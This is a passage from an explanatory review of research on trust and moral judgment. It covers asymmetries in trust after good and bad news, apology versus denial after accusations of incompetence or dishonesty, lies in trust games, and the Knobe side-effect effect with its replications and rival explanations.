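| 60 distrustful people | 4 | 2 |
| 20 undecided people | 3 | 3 |
| 20 trusting people | 2 | 4 |
| Average of all 100 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that trust is easier to lose than to gain. If there were 60 trusting people and 20 distrustful ones, the averages would swap and the researcher would conclude the opposite.

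*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one about nuclear power and one about the food industry. In both, people who already distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after either good or bad news. In the nuclear survey, they also judged bad news more informative than good news, and rated it more informative than trusting people did.

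A low opinion alone doesn't make bad news count for more. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a plant's managers are honest. Learning of a good act that honest managers are three times as likely to perform should raise that estimate to 43%. Learning instead of a bad act that dishonest managers are three times as likely to perform should lower it from 20% to 8%, which is a smaller change. So if distrustful people react more to bad news, they are probably interpreting the news differently, for example by dismissing a good safety record as publicity.

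In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tried to separate the effect of prior attitudes from a general bias towards bad news. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most of the public opposed. Bad events had more effect than good ones overall, as in Slovic's survey. But people with clearly positive or negative beliefs interpreted the events to fit those beliefs, so prior attitudes explained much of the pattern.

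Among people with intermediate attitudes, bad events still had more effect than good ones. This is the best evidence here that prior distrust doesn't fully explain the asymmetry. It isn't conclusive, because someone undecided about modified food may still distrust the companies that sell it or the officials who regulate it. The undecided would also show an asymmetry if the bad events were more extreme than the good ones.

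In a 2003 paper on food additives, White and three colleagues reported that bad news about food colourings had more effect than good news only among people who already disliked them. When they asked about vitamins, which people generally like, good news tended to have the larger effect. Eiser and White suggest that earlier researchers found bad news had more effect partly because they asked about hazards that most participants already viewed badly.

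### Mistakes that raise trust

People can also lose trust in someone who makes the right decision, or gain it in someone who makes a mistake. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, showed this with ideas from signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. A plant manager who responds to signs of danger may be right (a hit) or wrong (a false alarm), and one who dismisses them may be right (an all clear) or wrong (a miss).

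The researchers wrote two versions of each outcome, one in which the managers were open with the public and one in which they weren't. In the open false alarm, managers shut down the plant and warned residents, but the warning system turned out to be faulty. In the open miss, they admitted that they had been wrong to ignore storage tank corrosion that led to a toxic leak.

In an experiment with 64 people, trust fell by an average of 0.19 points after correct decisions and 0.39 after incorrect ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Openness mattered more. Trust rose by an average of 0.22 points when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they weren't. It rose even more after a false alarm that managers were open about than after a hit they were open about. Trust fell heavily only when managers concealed a miss, and fell much less when they admitted one.

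White and Eiser explain these results by cue diagnosticity. A false alarm is weak evidence that managers are incompetent, since even good equipment sometimes fails. But shutting down a plant and telling everyone why is strong evidence that they care about safety. One false alarm may be reassuring, but a long series probably isn't. Caution may also be less welcome when a false alarm hurts someone, as when a police officer shoots an innocent suspect.

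*Trust and Risk Communication in High-Risk Organisations* (2008) reports an experimental survey of 393 student nurses about risks at work. A lack of communication lowered their trust in those managing the risks more than open communication raised it. Employees may expect to be told about dangers at work, in which case silence surprises them more than openness does.

### Honesty and performance

Slovic's single rating of trust combined two judgments that later researchers tried to separate. Residents may doubt that a plant's managers share their concern for safety, or they may doubt that the managers can run the plant. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, call the first trust and the second confidence. In their model, trust comes from information about morality, meaning what an action reveals about someone's values. Confidence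 comes from information about performance, including past results and rules that limit what someone can do. Both can lead to cooperation, but trust affects how people interpret performance.

The distinction helps make sense of Slovic's results. Falsified records, a cover-up and lying to the government were among the events that damaged trust most, and all three suggest bad values. A serious accident that the plant brought under control did little damage to trust, although it sounds more dangerous than falsified records. This fits the contrast between honesty and skill in the research on character. But the survey wasn't designed to compare morality with performance, and one of its events, drunk employees, could suggest failures of both.

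Earle and Siegrist tested part of their model in Washington State and the German-speaking part of Switzerland. They varied whether officials made a decision fairly and whether the resulting policy was cautious about a risk. For issues that people considered morally important, fairness had no effect on trust, though in the American survey the policy itself did. For less important issues, fairness had a moderate effect. The main findings were similar in Switzerland.

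So a fair procedure may fail to build trust in the disputes where officials most need it. This doesn't show that trust is easier to lose than to gain, because when people cared about the issue, an unfair procedure didn't reduce their trust either.

Earle (2010), in *Trust in Risk Management*, found that most studies in the field were at least partly consistent with the distinction between trust and confidence. But the two can be hard to tell apart in research, which is the subject of Siegrist's *Trust and Confidence* (2010). Participants asked "how much do you trust the managers?" can't tell from the question which one the researcher means.

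Experiments with money also suggest that character affects how much competence matters. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to send to another, who receives a larger amount and decides how much to return. Zheng et al. (2023) ran four experiments with a modified version in *When Does Competence Matter* and found that the effect of competence on trust depended on the other player having good character. They suggest that assurances built into the situation may substitute for good character, much as a board that could close the plant reassured Slovic's participants.

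### What happens to trust over time?

Eiser and White argue that if one mistake could destroy trust permanently, there would soon be none left. This is a fair objection to Slovic's stronger language, but not to the asymmetry in his ratings, because trust can remain stable if each bad event has more effect but good events happen more often, as in the earlier theft example.

Richard Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, then questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. The disaster changed people's minds much less than the claim that trust can be destroyed instantly would suggest, although the survey measured attitudes to a technology rather than trust in managers, and the accident happened in another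 country.

Trust can also recover within a few years. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* examines British answers to the Eurobarometer, a series of European opinion surveys. After a run of bad news about biotechnology, trust in those managing its risks fell between 1996 and 1999, but it rose sharply between 1999 and 2002. This recovery seems to contradict the idea that trust falls quickly and rises slowly, but national averages can't show how much each event mattered. Trust might have recovered because there was less bad news, even if each bad story still had more effect than each good one.

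A repeated trust game allows a more direct test. Suppose a partner returns half the money for several rounds, then unexpectedly returns 70% to some players and 30% to others. Researchers could compare how much each group changes the amount it sends next. For the comparison to be fair, players must have been sending about half of what they could, so that they have equal room to send more or less. Researchers should also ask what players expect the partner to return, because players who fear losing money may send much less after a small disappointment even if their opinion of the partner has hardly changed.

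## Is trust harder to repair after dishonesty than after incompetence?

Suppose an accountant understates a client's income on a tax return, either through ignorance of the tax rules or on purpose. An apology may restore her employer's trust if she was incompetent, but it may do little good if she was dishonest.

Much of the research on repairing trust uses a model that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, and proposed that it depends on whether the other person seems to have the skills a task requires (ability), wish the truster well (benevolence), and keep to principles the truster finds acceptable (integrity). The main experiments on apology and denial compare ability, called competence in those studies, with integrity and leave out benevolence, so their results are hard to apply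 to someone who was honest and skilful but didn't care about the truster.

### The two messages in an apology

An apology should lower trust because it admits guilt, but it should also raise trust because it implies that the person will behave better. A denial may persuade people that the accused did nothing wrong, but it gives them no reason to expect better behavior.

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) used the idea of diagnosticity to predict that apologies would repair trust better than denials after incompetence, and that denials would work better after dishonesty. Cheating is strong evidence of dishonesty, so admitting it should do damage that a promise to change can't easily outweigh. A mistake is weaker evidence of incompetence, so admitting one should do less harm, and a promise to do better should be easier to believe.

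Confessing to a theft should damage trust less when the judge is already fairly sure of it. With the earlier invented figures, a judge with no prior opinion of a stranger should think him 95% likely to be dishonest after a theft, and 45% likely after he passes up a chance to steal. If the judge thinks an accusation of theft is as likely to be true as false, the chance of dishonesty is halfway between these figures, at 70%, and a confession raises it to 95%. But if the judge was already 90% sure of the theft, the chance of dishonesty was also 90%, so a confession adds only 5 points. A denial should therefore help most when the evidence is weak. Admitting a failure at a very hard task should do less damage, because in the earlier example inability was only 62% likely even when the failure was certain.

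### The job-candidate videos

Kim and colleagues asked 200 students, most of them in business school, to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched one of four videos of a job interview, which differed only in the accusation against the candidate and her response. The recruiter, who had no proof, said that people at the candidate's last firm had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. Depending on the video, they blamed her poor knowledge of the tax rules or said she had done it deliberately. The candidate then either took responsibility, apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

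To measure how much the accusation lowered trust, the researchers also questioned 71 other students before the accusation and again after it, before the candidate replied. The table combines the average ratings from both groups, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | What students rated | Before the accusation | After the accusation | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
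| Incompetence | Her competence | 5.64 | 2.68 | 4.56 | 4.46 |
| Dishonesty | Her integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Incompetence | Willingness to hire her | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty | Willingness to hire her | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

An apology restored about 64% of the lost belief in her competence but only 20% of the lost belief in her integrity. A denial restored about 76% of the lost belief in her integrity. These percentages are rough because different students gave the ratings before and after her response.

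Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, explained in Washington University in St. Louis' *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give a dishonest act more weight than any later repentance. The integrity ratings fit this explanation, but the hiring ratings make the chances of recovering from dishonesty look better. An apology recovered about 55% of the lost willingness to hire the dishonest candidate, not far below the 64% for the incompetent one. A denial of dishonesty recovered about 86%, more than either response did after an accusation of incompetence.

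When the candidate was accused of incompetence, students rated her competence almost the same whether she apologised or denied the mistake. This fits poorly with the theory that an apology helps because people expect her to become more competent. Students did rate her integrity higher if she apologised (5.32) than if she denied the mistake (4.27). Admitting a mistake is honest, while a denial that blames office politics may be a lie. The researchers also found that perceived integrity explained the combined effect of accusation and response on hiring. So the experiment supports their prediction about which response works better more strongly than their explanation of why apologies work after incompetence.

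Confessing to dishonesty may also do more harm simply because the charge is more serious, not because dishonesty is more diagnostic of character. The accusations did similar damage on some measures. Incompetence lowered ratings of competence by 2.96 points, dishonesty lowered ratings of integrity by 2.97, and both lowered students' willingness to take risks with the candidate by 1.48. But willingness to hire her fell by 2.84 points after the accusation of dishonesty and by 2.02 after the accusation of incompetence. A better experiment would add petty dishonesty, such as padding a taxi fare, and disastrous incompetence, such as designing a bridge that collapses. If seriousness explains the pattern, denial should work better than apology for the bridge, and apology should work better than denial for the taxi fare.

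The theory also has trouble explaining why trust fell by similar amounts after both accusations. If people discount a single failure, the accusation of incompetence should have done less damage than the accusation of dishonesty. Perhaps students thought the tax rules should be easy for a senior tax accountant, and so took the failure as strong evidence of incompetence. But then the theory gives less reason to expect an apology to work.

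### When the evidence comes out

A denial is risky if the truth may emerge later. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues showed 444 students the same videos, then a memo saying that the state accountancy board had investigated the candidate and either found her guilty or cleared her.

| Accusation and ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
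|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Incompetence, cleared | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty, cleared | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Once the board had found the candidate guilty of dishonesty, a denial no longer helped her. Students rated her integrity about as low as if she had confessed, and were much less willing to hire her. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a confession does little further harm when people are already nearly sure of the offence.

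Students were almost as willing to hire a guilty candidate who had apologised for dishonesty as one who had apologised for incompetence, even though they thought the dishonest candidate had far less integrity. They may have felt safe because the job came with a one-year contract and they could supervise the candidate. However, the guilty ruling used the word "malfeasance" for both accusations, which may have made the incompetent candidate look dishonest too.

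The researchers report that the best response still depended on the accusation after the board had ruled. This is true of the integrity ratings, but the difference in hiring came almost entirely from candidates whom the board had cleared. Students were less willing to hire a cleared candidate who had falsely confessed to fraud by apologising for it than one who had denied it.

### Shifting the blame or saying nothing

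Someone can also apologise without accepting all the blame. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, showed 189 students videos in which the accused person apologised and blamed either herself or outside causes. She regained more trust by blaming herself when the accusation was incompetence, but by blaming outside causes when it was dishonesty.

An excuse for dishonesty can help because it weakens the evidence about character, but people are less likely to believe it than an excuse for incompetence. The researchers concluded that dishonesty damages trust so much that even a doubtful excuse may be worth making.

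In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when the accused neither admits nor denies anything. They showed 102 American business students their version of the interview, in which some candidates said the details should stay between them and their former firm.

A second experiment, with 241 students in Singapore, was about a fictional chief executive called Jack Whitfield. He persuaded employees to take a pay cut by promising to give up some shares, but a news article reported that he had received them anyway. One version of the article suggested that when he made the promise, he knew the company couldn't take the shares back. The other suggested that he didn't understand the terms of his own pay. The table gives the ratings of his integrity on a scale from 1 to 7.

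| Experiment | Accusation | Apology | Denial | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | Incompetence | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Job candidate | Dishonesty | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Chief executive | Incompetence | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| Chief executive | Dishonesty | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

Silence never did better than the more effective of the other two responses, apology and denial. Ferrin and colleagues explain this with a theory that people believe a claim as soon as they understand it and reject it only afterwards, if something prompts them to. Silence gives them no such prompt, so they go on believing the accusation. If so, silence should do no better than the less effective response. This fits the results in Singapore but not the American results for dishonesty, where silence fell between apology and denial.

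The researchers consider it unfair to hold silence against someone, because they think it gives no information about guilt. Students in Singapore partly agreed, giving Whitfield's silence a median legitimacy rating of 4.33 out of 7. But if innocent people are more likely than guilty people to deny an accusation, silence is some evidence of guilt, and it is reasonable to trust a silent person less.

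### Lies in a game with money

*Prosocial Lies* (2014) notes that earlier research singles out deception as especially harmful to trust. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) measured that harm using real choices about money. All participants met the same selfish behaviour, but only some were also lied to. The study did not compare dishonesty with incompetence.

In each of seven rounds, 262 participants received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even if they had kept their money.

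Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a false promise, for example that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some participants received an apology, some a promise that the partner would always return $9, some both and some neither.

Among those who received neither, the earlier lies made no difference to how many people passed the money in the third round. A gap appeared as the partner began to behave well. According to the researchers' model, the deceived group was 15 percentage points less likely to pass the money in the fourth round, 30 in the fifth and 36 in the sixth. So the lies seem to have slowed the recovery of trust rather than made the initial loss worse, although trust may already have been too low in the third round to fall much further.

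Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception, but their experiment can't establish that. They estimated a permanent gap of 37 points, with a standard error of 17, by projecting from a curve fitted to a few rounds. The lies also made people more likely to pass their money in the second round, so the deceived group lost more. Some of that group's later caution may have been a reaction to the loss rather than the lie.

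This experiment also tested the two messages in an apology separately. A promise raised the likelihood that people would pass in the third round by 58 percentage points if their partner hadn't lied earlier, but by only about 7 points if their partner had. By the sixth round, the partner's good behaviour had restored trust almost as well without a promise as with one.

An apology alone, in which the partner admitted fault and expressed regret, had no detectable effect on the recovery of trust. One reason may be that participants already knew the partner had kept everything, so they learned nothing new from the admission. The apology in the job-candidate videos did help, perhaps partly because it included a promise that the mistake wouldn't happen again.

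### How large and stable is the difference?

The table gives estimates of how much the best response to an accusation depended on the type of accusation in the experiments by Kim, Ferrin and their colleagues. Each figure is the advantage of apology over denial after an accusation of incompetence, plus the advantage of denial over apology after an accusation of dishonesty. Zero would mean that the type of accusation made no difference. The figures are in points on the original scales, and those for the experiment with a ruling are averages across the guilty and cleared candidates.

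| Experiment | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire | Willingness to take risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate, no ruling (2004) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Job candidate, with ruling (2004) | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Job candidate, American students (2007) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Chief executive, Singapore (2007) | 1.3 | Not measured | 0.7 |

The difference is in the same direction throughout, but its size varies, and the 0.3 could easily be due to chance. It is largest in judgments of integrity and smaller in decisions about whether to rely on the person. In judgments of integrity, it was less than half as large for Whitfield as for the job candidate in the 2007 experiment with American students. Whitfield's denial accused employee representatives of misrepresenting the facts, which may have made it less appealing than the candidate's complaint about office politics. The two experiments also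 differed in country, age and setting, so comparing them can't show which of these factors mattered.

*Denial outperforms apology* (Fuoli et al.) reports that experiments have consistently found that denial repairs trust better after violations of integrity, and apology after violations of competence. But the experiments it cites come from an overlapping group of researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if independent teams had run them.

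Some independent evidence supports the claim about dishonesty. In a 1988 experiment by Sigal and three colleagues, a political candidate accused of sexual or financial misconduct received more votes after denying it than after apologising. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi also summarise research on organisations, which found that trust fell more after integrity violations than after failures of competence, and that apologies did less to restore it.

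Most participants in the job-candidate and chief-executive experiments were judging someone who had never harmed them. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that people may answer questions about an imaginary offence the way they think they should, and that an apology can make people like someone more without making them willing to rely on that person.

The results may also change in longer relationships. In a 2002 experiment by Bottom and three colleagues, after a short interaction, admitting an uncooperative act restored cooperation better than denying it, but denial could work better after a longer one. Some theorists expect betrayal to do more damage in an established relationship. Diagnosticity could predict the opposite, since an accountant's ten years of honest work give an employer a lot of evidence to weigh against one confession. But the confession might also make the employer wonder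 how many of the earlier returns were false.

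## Why are harmful side effects judged more intentional than helpful ones?

In the job-candidate videos, students judged the same false tax return differently depending on whether the accountant had filed it on purpose. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, found that people's answers about intention can also depend on whether the result was good or bad. This suggests that people may not always settle what someone intended before deciding how much to blame them.

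Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In both, the vice-president proposes a new programme that will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. In both, the chairman says he doesn't care at all about the effect on the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and the predicted harm or benefit follows.

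When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe got a similar result from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. When the order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, while 30% said he had acted intentionally in moving them out of danger when the order did that.

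This pattern is called the side-effect effect or the Knobe effect. In 1997, Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle concluded that people call an effect intentional only if someone was trying to bring it about. The chairman isn't trying to harm or help the environment, so on that view people should call neither effect intentional. By 2003 Knobe thought that conclusion was too hasty, and the results matched his prediction.

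Participants also rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise the chairman or lieutenant deserved. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise. People who gave more of either were more likely to call the effect intentional. Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise might be why people judged harmful effects intentional more often than helpful ones.

### How well does the effect replicate?

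*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychological findings in many laboratories, tested the chairman stories on 7,982 people. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how intentional the side effect was, the average rating was 5.34 for the harm and 2.17 for the help. The difference was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's study, and it was statistically significant in about 95% of the samples. Several other well-known effects it tested shrank to almost nothing.

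FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a second successful replication. It came from a project in which Cova and colleagues repeated studies in experimental philosophy.

In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the stories to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. The gap was even wider than Knobe's, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and 7.5% calling the help intentional.

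The size of the gap varied between groups. Compared with people born in Germany to non-immigrant families, first-generation immigrants were about 10 percentage points less likely to call the harm intentional and 11 points more likely to call the help intentional. The gap was wider than average among managers and narrower among members of religious communities. Personality made no clear difference. These comparisons were exploratory, and there were so many that some of the differences may be due to chance.

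Other researchers have found the effect in preschool children and in several countries, but it may not be universal. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh found no significant asymmetry among Iranian participants in any of several stories. This could be due to a difference in culture, but it could also be due to different stories or a different translation of "intentionally".

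### Is it about morality or blame?

A review called *The Knobe Effect* divides the explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that don't. Knobe's own is of the first kind. He came to argue that moral considerations are part of how people normally decide whether an act is intentional. If so, people who say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally are using the concept correctly, and the concept is partly for evaluating behaviour as well as predicting and explaining it.

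The chairman stories support this view because they differ in little except whether the side effect is good or bad. But *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* (Uttich and Lombrozo, 2010) describes two cases that don't fit, both tested by Phelan and Sarkissian in 2006. In one, a company president increases total sales with a plan that lowers sales in one division. Most people said he lowered them intentionally, although they didn't think this was bad or that he deserved blame. In the other, a city planner cleans up pollution with a plan that will put people out of work, and says he feels awful about it. People thought the job losses were bad but didn't say he had caused them intentionally. So a side effect doesn't have to be bad for people to call it intentional, and being bad isn't enough.

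Another explanation is that anger at the chairman, or a wish to blame him, leads people to exaggerate his intention. In the German survey, people who called the harm intentional gave him an average of 5.3 out of 6 for blame, while those who didn't gave him 3.7. But people ordinarily blame intentional harm more, so the same difference would appear if they judged intention first. Two other findings count against this explanation. Managers were more likely than others to call the harm intentional, yet they blamed the chairman about as much as everyone else. People also called the company president's side effect intentional without blaming him.

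The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argued in 2004 that people answer as they do because of what the answer implies in conversation. Saying that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally may sound like excusing him, so people say he did. As Knobe pointed out in a reply, they accept his finding about how people use the word "intentionally" but disagree with him about what it shows.

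If people say "intentionally" only to express blame, they should say it less often once they have blamed the chairman another way. In the German survey, Schmidt-Petri and colleagues asked how much blame he deserved before asking about intention, and nine out of ten people still called the harm intentional. But rating his blame first may have made people more reluctant to give an answer that seemed to excuse him. A better test would ask only some participants about blame first and compare their answers about intention with everyone else's.

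Giving people more ways to describe the act seems to change their answers. In 2010, Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle let participants choose from several descriptions of what someone had done. Participants rarely chose the one that said a bad side effect was intentional, and they distinguished causing it intentionally from causing it knowingly. Someone who thinks the chairman harmed the environment knowingly but not on purpose has no good answer to a yes-or-no question about intention, and may say "yes" because "no" sounds too lenient.

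The wording can't fully explain the asymmetry, because a similar one appears when the question is about knowledge rather than intention. In 2010, James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter asked whether the chairman knew that the programme would affect the environment. People were more willing to say that he knew about the harm than about the benefit, even though the vice-president had told him equally plainly in both stories.

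### Accepted costs and deeper values

*The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008) proposed that people see the harm as a cost the chairman knowingly accepts to make a profit, and consider such costs intentional. A helpful side effect isn't a cost, so they don't consider it intentional. Machery tested this without moral content, using stories about a man who orders the largest smoothie in a shop. In one version the man has to pay an extra dollar, and in the other he gets a free cup. Most people said he paid the dollar intentionally but didn't get the cup intentionally.

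This is good evidence that the asymmetry can occur without a moral wrong. But paying the dollar is arguably a means of getting the drink rather than a side effect, and everyone agrees that people use means intentionally.

The philosopher Ron Mallon answered with a story in which a terrorist attacks Americans and, as a side effect, either hurts Australians or helps orphans. The terrorist considers both side effects good, so neither is a cost to him. People still said he hurt the Australians intentionally but didn't help the orphans intentionally. Machery could reply that readers struggle to imagine anyone not seeing harm as a cost, but then his explanation would depend on what readers consider a cost rather than on a cost the terrorist accepts.

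Sripada (2011), in *Mental state attributions and the side-effect effect*, argued that people judge whether a side effect was intentional by asking whether it fits the person's deeper values. The chairman seems to care about profit and not about nature, so harming the environment fits his values, while helping it happens in spite of them. Sripada compared matched stories to separate moral factors from mental states, and concluded that the values people attribute to someone explain the effect better than that person's desires or the morality of the outcome.

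This explanation also works for the city planner, because putting people out of work doesn't fit the values of someone who feels awful about it. The terrorist is harder to explain, because he approves of helping orphans. Readers may not believe that kindness is one of a terrorist's deeper values.

### What breaking a norm reveals

Uttich and Lombrozo begin with the example of a speaker who wears a black academic gown at a graduation ceremony. We learn nothing about her tastes, because custom requires the gown. If she wears it in a café, we start to wonder what she wants or believes, because she must have a reason strong enough to outweigh the usual reasons for dressing like everyone else.

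Uttich and Lombrozo argue that norms explain the side-effect effect. Because norms give people a reason to avoid harming the environment, a chairman who harms it must have a stronger reason to go ahead. A chairman who helps it is doing what the norm favours, which reveals little about him. They compare this explanation with the cue-diagnosticity theory of how people judge character.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chairman who cares about the environment approves a profitable but harmful plan 10% of the time, and one who doesn't care approves it 90% of the time. Someone who started with even odds should be 90% sure that a chairman who approves the plan doesn't care. But almost any chairman would approve a profitable plan that also helped the environment. If one who cares approves it 99% of the time and one who doesn't care approves it 95% of the time, approval raises the probability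 that he cares only from 50% to 51%.

This inference is only about what the chairman values, so people need a further step to conclude that he harmed the environment intentionally. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest two possible steps. People may decide that putting profit above the environment is close enough to wanting the harm. Or they may call an act intentional when someone clearly had an alternative and rejected it, as the chairman did when he ignored the usual reason not to pollute.

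The chairman states his attitude in both stories, which is a problem for this account. If readers believe him when he says he doesn't care, his decision should tell them little more. Uttich and Lombrozo reply that only the harmful plan shows how he ranks the environment against profit, because the helpful plan doesn't force him to choose. This is reasonable, but readers could guess the ranking from his statement that profit is all he wants. Uttich and Lombrozo explain the city planner's case by saying that readers believe his regret, so readers should presumably believe the chairman's indifference too.

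Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, also explains the asymmetry by norms but doesn't need this inference. According to Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019), he argues that someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but someone who knowingly follows a norm may not be following it intentionally. A driver who knows she is speeding breaks the limit intentionally, even if she doesn't care about the limit. A driver whose old car can't go any faster knows he is keeping to the limit, but he isn't doing so intentionally. On this view, the harmful chairman breaks a norm intentionally simply because he knows he is breaking it.

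Hindriks has a related explanation based on people's beliefs about normative reasons (considerations that count for or against an act) and how people respond to them. The chairman ignored a reason not to harm the environment.

### Separating norms from badness

Harming the environment is both bad and against the norm, so the original stories can't show which of the two affects judgments of intent. Uttich and Lombrozo therefore kept the harm the same and changed the norm. In one story, the chairman approves a plan with a 25% chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurs. Some participants read that the industry's standard allows a risk of up to 45%, while others read that it allows only 5%.

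In an earlier conference paper, *Moral norms inform mental state ascriptions*, they reported a version of this experiment with 431 students. The table compares its results with their other results. Participants, most of them students, rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it was to say that the chairman or doctor brought about the side effect intentionally.

| Story | Follows the norm | Breaks the norm |
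|---|---|---|
| Chairman, original story | 1.4 (helps) | 5.3 (harms) |
| Doctor whose treatment also affects the patient's stomach | 2.3 (helps) | 4.5 (harms) |
| Chairman, 5% chance of the side effect | 2.4 (helps) | 4.3 (harms) |
| Chairman, 95% chance of the side effect | 2.3 (helps) | 5.5 (harms) |
| Chairman, 25% chance of harm, which occurs | 4.4 (standard allows 45%) | 5.0 (standard allows 5%) |

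Students rated the same harm as more intentional when the chairman broke the industry's standard, so the norm matters. But the rating rose by only about half a point, roughly a seventh of the difference between harm and help in the original story. Even when the chairman kept within the standard, the rating was above the midpoint. Uttich and Lombrozo reasonably suggest that students still applied a general norm against harming the environment. If so, the experiment can't separate the effect of that norm from the effect of how bad the harm was.

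The effect also appeared when the norm had nothing to do with morality. In one story, a new programme will turn a company's "Gizmos" black. The chairman doesn't care about the colour, but the industry's convention is to make them darker than blue in one version of the story and lighter than blue in the other. In an experiment with 300 students, which also included stories about a doctor and a trucking company, people rated the side effect as more intentional when it broke the norm, whether the norm was moral or conventional. The difference between the two kinds of norm was small enough to be due to chance.

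Someone who thinks badness drives these judgments could object that students learned from the industry's standard which risks were bad. Uttich and Lombrozo's next experiment used side effects that students already firmly considered good or bad, such as making townspeople ill or slowing global warming. The person responsible worked either for a superhero or for a supervillain whose henchmen were supposed to do as much evil as possible, so a henchman who helped people was breaking the norm.

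In the superhero stories, students rated the harm as more intentional than the help, as usual. In the supervillain stories, this pattern disappeared, and the average rating was slightly higher for help than for harm. The students themselves still considered the harm bad and the help good, so their personal moral views don't explain the change.

This is the best evidence that people can judge intention by norms other than their own. But the experiment had only 96 students, with eight reading each version. The students also had to answer as the supervillain's assistant, so they may have said what they thought an evil assistant would say. A loyal assistant would consider kindness bad, so a version of Knobe's theory could predict the same result. The evidence would be stronger if readers who answered as themselves also judged the henchman's kindness more intentional than his cruelty.

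A later test went against the norm account. Papadopoulos (2024) gave the person in the story a psychiatric diagnosis to change the norms readers applied, but their ratings of intention didn't change. A diagnosis is an indirect way to change those norms, though, because readers may expect someone with a psychiatric disorder to behave unusually and still think that person has the same reason as anyone else not to hurt people.

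### Which explanations survive?

The cases of the company president, the smoothie and the black Gizmos show that the effect doesn't require a moral wrong or a wish to blame. Moral judgment could still increase the effect when there is a wrong, which might be why it is so large in the chairman stories and so small when only an industry standard changes.

The norm account is the most general of those that remain. People usually have a reason to avoid a drawback, so accepting one can reveal their priorities, just as breaking a norm can. Uttich and Lombrozo think the terrorist case fits too, because readers apply their own norm against hurting Australians unless the story firmly replaces it. This makes the account harder to refute, because almost any result could fit if researchers can choose which norm readers had in mind. A fair test would measure beforehand which norms readers think apply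 and how strongly.

Sripada's explanation is compatible with the norm account, since people can learn what someone values when he breaks a norm. But we can tell the two apart by first telling readers that the chairman has ignored the environment in every decision for 20 years. If harm seems more intentional because it reveals his values, the gap between harm and help should shrink, since readers have little left to learn about them. If people judge intention by whether the result fits his values, the gap should remain, because only the harm fits them.

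Several explanations may each be partly right. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues argue that there is almost certainly no single true explanation, because some people don't show the effect and its strength varies between groups. But everyone could reason in the same way and still give different answers if they disagreed about the norms. For example, someone who thinks a chairman's only duty is to his shareholders may not believe he broke a norm by polluting.

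### Intent and lasting character

A judgment of intent is about one act, while a trait inference is about how someone tends to behave. A driver who keeps forgetting to signal doesn't forget on purpose, but people can still conclude that she is careless. If a man tells one deliberate lie in 20 years, that lie may be weak evidence of how honest he is.

To judge the man's intent, we compare how likely his words were if he meant to deceive with how likely they were if he was mistaken. To judge his character, we compare how often dishonest and honest people tell such lies. If honest people sometimes tell that kind of lie, strong evidence that he meant to deceive can be weak evidence that he is dishonest.

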